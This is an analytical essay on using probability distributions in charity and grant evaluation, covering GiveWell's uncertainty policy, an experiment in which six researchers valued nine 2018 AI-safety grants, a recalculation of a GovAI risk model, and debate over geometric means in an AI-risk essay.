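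Under the Bayesian formula, with a prior centred on no effect, an 87% cut is right if the trial's error is about 2.6 times the prior's standard deviation. The corresponding ratio for vitamin A is 0.6. GiveWell said it doesn't use formal Bayesian techniques for such adjustments, though a year earlier it had said it took a Bayesian approach to deworming.

GiveWell argued that if the inputs already contain this scepticism, deciding by a low percentile would penalise uncertain programmes twice. This is correct if the inputs are independent and each is the mean of GiveWell's beliefs after weighing all the evidence. The total is then also a mean, and the programme with the highest mean will not, on average, do worse than estimated, so a further penalty can only distort the ranking.

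GiveWell also considered removing its adjustments and making a single Bayesian correction to the final result. It rejected this because its staff have better intuitions about inputs than about final results. They can judge whether deworming could plausibly raise income by 10%, but have much less sense of how cost-effective a deworming programme should be. Correcting only the final result would also leave GiveWell without a best guess for the effect on income and make mistakes in individual inputs harder to notice.

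GiveWell prefers spreadsheets, where staff and donors who don't program can inspect every assumption. This is a reason against using Squiggle or Python, but not against using distributions. GiveWell was considering spreadsheet add-ins that run simulations.

GiveWell's last objection was that simulation misses structural uncertainty, because it covers only the inputs that someone has put in the model. A point estimate misses it too, so this is an argument against relying on the simulated spread rather than against calculating it. Relying on the spread is riskiest when evaluators quantify a larger share of the uncertainty for some programmes than for others. Rao described one charity with precise trials from a different setting and another with less precise trials from the setting where it works. If the evaluator enters only the trials' confidence intervals, the second charity looks more uncertain,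 even if the doubt about whether the first charity's results apply in its own setting is larger. Rao concluded that GiveWell should quantify every input, whereas GiveWell cited the same kind of problem as a reason not to rank by a percentile.

GiveWell changed its reporting policy, promising 25th and 75th percentiles for key inputs and simulations for some final results, including those of its top charities. It expected the change to show readers how uncertain the estimates were, to identify the inputs most worth researching, and to make staff check whether a best guess was really a mean. It would still rank programmes by best guesses and did not expect its grants to change much.

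An illustration for AMF's nets in Uganda gave a best guess of 18 times the value of cash transfers, with quartiles of 7 and 27. GiveWell obtained the quartiles by simulation, whereas for StrongMinds it had combined all the pessimistic inputs. Quartiles show that the estimate is rough, but because they cover only the middle half of the distribution, they give little information about the tail, which can determine the mean. A lognormal distribution with these quartiles has a mean of about 23 and a 90% interval from 3 to 71, while a normal distribution with the same quartiles has a mean of 17.

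In its acknowledgements, GiveWell thanks five contest entrants who wrote about uncertainty: Haber, Bates, Rokebrand, Nolan and Rao. Sempere is not among them. His post asked for much of what GiveWell then promised, but so did several longer entries that did more of the analysis, and GiveWell credited those.

### Noisy inputs

GiveWell's defence assumes that its inputs are carefully considered beliefs, but its own review found some that were not. GiveWell had estimated how much insecticide resistance weakens nets by averaging laboratory tests on mosquitoes within each country. In many countries, the results ranged from 0% to 100% of mosquitoes killed. The averages implied that resistance removed 59% of the nets' effect in Chad but 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, so on that input alone, nets looked about twice as effective in Nigeria. GiveWell thought the difference was mostly noise and might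 have led it to wrongly direct money away from Chad.

In another case, GiveWell estimated the share of childhood diarrhoea deaths caused by rotavirus by dividing one set of estimated deaths by another. The result was 2% in the Indian state of Bihar and 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria. The Bihar figure implied that the rotavirus vaccine would prevent almost no diarrhoea deaths there, although a trial in India had found that it halved severe rotavirus illness. This error mattered less because preventing rotavirus is only part of the benefit of childhood vaccination.

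As GiveWell says, both faults are easier to fix in the input than in the total. But the single average for resistance in Chad hid test results that ranged from 0% to 100%, and an analyst who had to give an interval would have had to confront them. GiveWell also admitted that it had not audited every assumption. Its *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* lists further problems, including outdated assumptions about resistance and an allowance for indirect deaths that ranges from 0.75 for nets to over 2 for water chlorination. Distributions would not have exposed the inconsistency in that allowance, which appears only when someone compares the models.

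GiveWell also cannot check whether its adjustments are the right size. It never observes the true effect of deworming on income, so the 87% cut may be too large or too small. It concedes that Haber's method might be more accurate. Any error in the cut carries over to the final estimate. If deworming should keep 20% of the measured effect instead of 13%, the income benefit is 54% larger. The adjustments therefore reduce the optimizer's curse but don't remove it, because GiveWell will still tend to favour programmes whose discounts happen to be too small.

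### The promised ranges

In December 2023 GiveWell said it would add simulations to its revised models for top charities before publishing them. Some time after June 2024, a reader of its reply on the EA Forum asked whether GiveWell had published any analysis covering the uncertainty in all inputs. Alex Cohen, a GiveWell researcher, answered that it should have added the promised ranges for final results but had not. The full analyses had run into problems, and GiveWell had prioritized publishing updated reports without them. Cohen said the ranges would follow, but that GiveWell still did not plan to base decisions on them.

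GiveWell partly kept its promise in the page for the $96 million net grant, published in December 2025. The page's example for Nigeria gives 25th and 75th percentiles for eight inputs and shows how each would change the result by itself. The malaria death rate matters most, moving the estimate from 7 to 22 times cash. The final line is a single number, 15. GiveWell's spreadsheet for nets also has a sheet that resets selected inputs to their quartiles.

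A reader can roughly combine the eight ranges by assuming that the inputs are independent and their errors multiply. The final quartiles are then a factor of 4.5 apart, compared with 3.9 in the Uganda example. They are about 7 and 32 if 15 is the median, and about 4 and 17 if it is the mean, which is what GiveWell says its inputs should be. The calculation is only as reliable as the input ranges, several of which look like rules of thumb: 25% either side of the best guess for cost, 50% for the death rate and 20% for the nets' effect. By contrast, the range for cost in the Uganda example was lopsided, from $18 to $30 around a best guess of $22.

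In its general guidance on impact estimates, last updated in November 2025, GiveWell (2021) calls them "often highly uncertain" and rounds the cost of saving a life up to the nearest $500 to avoid false precision. For nets the figure is $5,500, so the rounding suggests a margin of less than 10%, far narrower than the range between the quartiles for a single grant.

On its main cost-effectiveness page, updated in September 2026, GiveWell calls its numbers "extremely rough" and advises against taking them literally. The page describes a funding bar of six times the benchmark but doesn't mention simulations or ranges. GiveWell also reports there that new research has made GiveDirectly's cash programme look three to four times more cost-effective than it had thought. Dividing Nolan's mean of $469 per doubling of consumption by three to four would give $117 to $156. The lower end of Nolan's 95%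 interval was $131, so the revised figure would be at the edge of that interval. GiveWell's newer estimate also counts deaths averted by the cash, a benefit that a distribution of costs per doubling of consumption could not include.

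## Estimates of AI-safety grants and wider adoption

Funders of AI-safety research have no equivalent of the trials and mortality statistics that GiveWell can start from, so any estimate of a grant's value rests on judgement. QURI designed Squiggle to record such judgements. In 2022 Sempere asked six researchers to value nine AI-safety grants using distributions, and reported the results in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*.

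### Six researchers and nine grants

The nine grants were all the AI-safety grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, made in 2018. They included $1,145,000 for research at UC Berkeley and $429,770 for the Oxford group that became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sempere recruited friends and colleagues who already knew the field, including QURI's founder, Ozzie Gooen, and sent them a briefing on each grant. Six researchers had taken part in an earlier trial. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Sempere justified that trial partly by estimating that the group would influence several million dollars of grants.

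AI-safety grants have no agreed unit of benefit, so the researchers gave relative estimates of the form "grant A is x to y times as valuable as grant B". They defined a grant's value as the difference the money made, which could be small if another funder would have paid. Jaime Sevilla, for example, judged a seminar series at the Wilson Center to be 1 to 10 times as valuable as Stanford's research on machine-learning security, though he saw few results from either.

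If the seminars are judged to be 1 to 10 times as valuable as the Stanford research, Squiggle represents that range as a lognormal distribution with a mean of 4.04. The same judgement implies that the research is 0.1 to 1 times as valuable as the seminars, but the mean of that distribution is 0.40, not 0.25 (1 divided by 4.04). The average relative value of two grants therefore depends on which one is used as the unit of comparison. Using medians avoids this inconsistency but ignores the tail.

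Most of the researchers made their estimates in two ways. First, they compared pairs of grants in an app, which derived a single scale from their answers, even if the answers contradicted one another. Then they compared each grant with a reference grant in the same category, and the reference grants with one year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The notebook *Relative value comparisons within clusters public* (2022) lists five such categories, including "AI governance" and "prosaic AI alignment research". After seeing both sets of answers, the researchers gave a best guess. About a month later they discussed the grants for an hour and divided roughly 100 units of value among them. The whole process took each person two to three hours.

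The two methods often gave incompatible answers. For the five researchers who used both, the two 90% intervals did not overlap in 19 of 45 cases. One researcher had one such case and another had six. Intervals of equal width should fail to overlap only about 2% of the time, or once in 45 cases, if the estimates' errors are independent and as large as the intervals imply. The mismatches surprised Sempere, who thought the intervals were too narrow, since many spanned only a factor of ten. Unclear instructions may have contributed by leading some researchers to give a range for a grant's expected value instead of its actual value.

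After the discussion, the estimates mostly agreed. All six intervals for GovAI contained the values between 48 and 54, with one researcher's running from 48 to 90 and another's from −16 to 54. But the widest, 0.1 to 1000, would overlap with almost any estimate. If it is treated as a lognormal distribution, it has a median of 10 and a mean of about 500, five times the value that the researchers were dividing among all nine grants. Sempere suspected that participants had given little thought to the means of very wide distributions. The published comparison also compares means from before the discussion with medians from after it, so readers cannot tell exactly how much anyone's estimates changed.

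### Agreement and accuracy

Sempere calls the convergence a "weak and positive signal of accuracy". Sharing evidence should move people towards agreement, but so will deferring to the most confident speaker. One participant attributed the convergence to common sense and to people moving points between grants, and thought the pairwise comparisons contributed little.

The researchers also had much in common from the start, because one person had chosen them all and sent them the same briefing, parts of which were opinion. Sempere was not particularly worried that the briefing would anchor their answers, as long as the result was accurate. The forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Sempere would naturally think so, since the opinions were Sempere's own.

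Averaging six opinions reduces the typical error by nearly 60% if the errors are independent, but by only about a quarter if any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5. Discussion tends to raise the correlation, which brings the answers closer together even if they don't become more accurate. Sempere suggested that a separate group could value the same grants independently, which would be a better test.

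### The case for asking for single numbers

A commenter on the forum thought Sempere should have asked for point estimates of expected value, because distributions had made the exercise slower and more error-prone for little benefit. The results do contain such errors. For one grant, the combined interval went down to −73, although no individual researcher had gone below −2.4. One researcher's interval for the same grant, 250 to 320, did not contain their own median of 35.

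The commenter also asked what the distributions meant. If a line of research has an 80% chance of being useless, a researcher could multiply its value by 0.2 or put 80% of the distribution near zero. Another person in the thread replied that multiplying gives the expected value, while the distribution shows the spread of outcomes, and that the choice depends on which one the researcher wants. They defended distributions because they reveal disagreements and allow value-of-information calculations, but conceded that point estimates might have been better for this analysis.

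The commenter has the better argument when the goal is to rank nine grants, because a ranking by expected value needs only means and the researchers' spreads were unreliable. But the experiment's most useful finding, that the researchers contradicted themselves by more than their stated uncertainty, required intervals.

Sempere estimated the total time at 20 to 40 hours. At that rate, the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time workers could estimate the value of every grant that effective altruists make in a year, a number Sempere guessed to be 300 to 1,000. For more important decisions, Sempere recommended a slower method that models the steps by which a grant could have its effect.

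### The GovAI estimate

Sempere illustrated the slower method with GovAI, to which one researcher had attributed 71% of the nine grants' total value. In the model, GovAI reduces existential risk by making artificial general intelligence (AGI) more likely to go well if DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds it in Britain before 2030. Sempere first used point estimates, then replaced most of them with 90% intervals, cut off at 0 and 1. The means below are calculated from the lognormal formulas with those cut-offs.

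| Input | Point estimate | Interval | Mean of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.090 |
| Built in Britain, if so | 0.30 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.251 |
| Built by DeepMind, if so | 0.90 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.890 |
| Goes well without GovAI | 0.50 | none | none |
| Improvement due to GovAI | 0.05 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.026 |
| Product | 0.081% | | 0.052% |

The point version wrongly halves the benefit by multiplying it by 0.50. GovAI raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%, which is already a gain of five percentage points. Without the extra factor, the point estimate is 0.162%.

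Sempere reports 0.52% for the distributional version, about six times the point estimate, but gives 0.72% later in the same post. The printed code draws the four inputs independently, so the mean of their product is the product of their means, which is 0.052% and matches neither figure. Squiggle's default of a thousand samples would give a standard error of about 12% of that mean, far too small to explain a tenfold difference. The most likely explanation for the 0.52% is a misplaced decimal point.

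The distributional estimate is lower than the point estimate because Sempere changed the inputs, not because he used distributions. Calculating with only the four means would also give 0.052%. He dropped the factor of 0.50 and revised the other inputs, above all the improvement due to GovAI, which he had changed his mind about, according to a note in the code.

The distribution shows how uncertain the model's estimate is. Its median is about 0.011%, and its 90% interval runs from roughly 0.0006% to 0.2%, a factor of nearly 400. A spread this wide makes a tenfold error easy to miss. Sempere remarked that a difference of about one order of magnitude between the two versions should not be surprising.

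The correction does not overturn Sempere's conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity. Sempere valued each 0.01% reduction in risk at $100 million to $1 billion, a price taken from another forum post. At that price, a 0.72% reduction is worth $7.2 billion to $72 billion, and a 0.052% reduction is worth $520 million to $5.2 billion. Even the lowest of these figures is about 1,200 times the 2018 grant, although the model covers all of GovAI's work.

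The conclusion depends much more on the assumed improvement. Sempere inferred it mainly from the fact that GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, had become DeepMind's head of long-term strategy and governance. Lifland thought the estimate was too optimistic and left out GovAI's most important effect, bringing more people into the field. Wider intervals would not have revealed that omission, because it concerns the model's structure.

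The 12% probability of AGI before 2030 dates from 2022, and AI has advanced quickly since then. Raising it to 50% would multiply the point estimate by about four, if the other inputs stayed the same.

### *Dissolving AI Risk*

*Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay by Alex Bates, applies the approach of the Fermi paradox paper to AI. Sempere had listed Bates's review of GiveWell's models as earlier work. The essay treats a catastrophe from out-of-control AI as a chain of events that must all happen, each with an uncertain probability, so one low probability anywhere in the chain makes the whole risk low. Bates entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The forum version, posted under the name Froolow, gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for this risk.

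The simulated risks varied widely. Bates found a 33.2% chance that we live in a world where the risk is below 1% and a 7.6% chance that it exceeds 35%. The 1.6% figure is the geometric mean of the simulated risks, which a few very low values can pull down a long way. Their ordinary mean is 9.65%, about six times as high.

In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, one critic questioned whether the geometric mean could serve as the probability of a catastrophe. A simple example supports the critic. Suppose a catastrophe requires two events, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The risk is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with a geometric mean of 9% and an ordinary mean of 25%. Someone who bet against many independent catastrophes of this kind would lose 25% of the bets, the same share as if both probabilities were known to be 50%.

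The effect also depends on how the modeller frames the problem. Suppose that humanity survives only if two safeguards both work, with the same uncertainty about each. The median chance of survival is 9%, so the median risk is 91%. The mean risk is 75%, which is again the same as with two point estimates of 50%. Uncertainty therefore lowers the median risk in the first model and raises it in the second, but doesn't change the mean in either.

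Another objection was that the geometric mean depends on how the possible worlds are described. Someone who expects a coin to land heads half the time can describe one kind of world, in which the chance of heads is 50%, or two equally likely kinds, in which it is 0% or 100%. The ordinary mean is 50% under either description, but the geometric mean is 50% under the first and zero under the second.

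Bates replied that acting on the mean is wrong for many important decisions, and compared it to buying trousers with 1.97 legs. This is a fair defence of showing the distribution, because a funder deciding whether to study the risk needs to know that research might reveal it to be very low or very high. But the contest asked for probabilities, and the distributions made little difference to those. The critic found Bates's 9.65% to be in line with the Future Fund's own starting figures, which included about 9% before 2100.

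### Adoption by other evaluators

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises effective altruist funders, has promoted distributions without depending on Squiggle. Its methods notes, *MonteCarlo ‘Fermi est.’*, describe rough calculations as central to its work and explain how to give each variable an explicit, justified distribution. The notes start from Douglas Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything*, use R for their example and include a talk by David Reinstein and Sam Nolan. They are partly a proposal, since Reinstein writes only that the organisation may want to build these methods into its data analysis.

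The example in the notes estimates how often a marble drawn from an urn will match the colour of most marbles in that urn, if every mix of two colours is equally likely. The exact answer is 75%. A simulation of 1,000 urns gave 72.7%, and one of a million gave 75.0%.

Errors of this kind can be much larger in models of existential risk. On the EA Forum, Dan Keys considered a project with a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. The project might prevent extinction in none, one, two or three of 150,000 simulations. The average is 1.5, but there is a 22% chance of none, in which case the simulation would value the project at zero. Keys suggests calculating the chance of preventing extinction separately, simulating only the value of doing so, and then combining the two. The expected value is then the product of the two means.

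The Future Fund began experimenting with Squiggle in 2022 to estimate the value of its grants, but it closed that November when FTX collapsed. The fund had also given QURI about $200,000, so it was hardly an independent customer. Open Philanthropy's team for comparing priorities across global catastrophic risks would have been a natural user of estimates like Sempere's, but Gooen heard that Open Philanthropy removed or restructured the team in mid-2025 and moved most of its staff to other work.

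Little of this can be credited to Sempere. Bates and Nolan were working on uncertainty in GiveWell's models before Sempere's contest entry, and Hubbard's book comes from the business world. According to Salisbury, GiveWell had considered distributions earlier but doubted they would inform its decisions enough to justify the time and complexity.

### Squiggle since 2022

QURI released Squiggle 0.10.0 in January 2025, which added support for projects made of several models, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference that relies partly on summaries by a language model. In January 2026 the wiki still described QURI's users as mainly effective altruists and rationalists.

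QURI has also released Squiggle AI, which uses a language model to write Squiggle code from a description in ordinary English. Gooen reports in *Introducing Squiggle AI* that it cut the time needed to build a model from 2–3 hours to 10–30 minutes. Gooen is the tool's developer and main user, and had no quantitative measure of its output quality. Over several months, 30 people outside QURI ran it 168 times. At 10 to 35 cents a run, those runs would have cost less than $60 in total.

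A commenter on *Introducing Squiggle AI* had found spreadsheets inadequate at the forecasting company FutureSearch and used Squiggle instead, by giving the language's documentation to the AI model Claude. This is evidence of some use beyond QURI. But an AI model can write fifteen lines of Python as easily as one line of Squiggle, so Squiggle's shorter notation now matters mostly to people who read the code. Faster coding also doesn't produce better intervals. QURI warns that Squiggle AI tends to be overconfident, the same fault that Sempere found in the six researchers.

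Sempere now works on Sentinel, a team that forecasts global risks. In *All of NunoSempere's Comments + Replies*, he argues that effective altruists who build forecasting and reasoning tools often neglect reaching users, and that most such tools will probably fail as a result. Gooen felt this was aimed at QURI and replied that it was hard to develop software, run a nonprofit and do outreach with a team that was then "mainly just me".

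Sentinel's weekly briefs often give single probabilities. In August 2025, for example, its forecasters lowered their estimate of the chance of a ceasefire in Ukraine by October from 27% to 9%. A ceasefire either happens by the deadline or it doesn't, so one probability describes the whole distribution.
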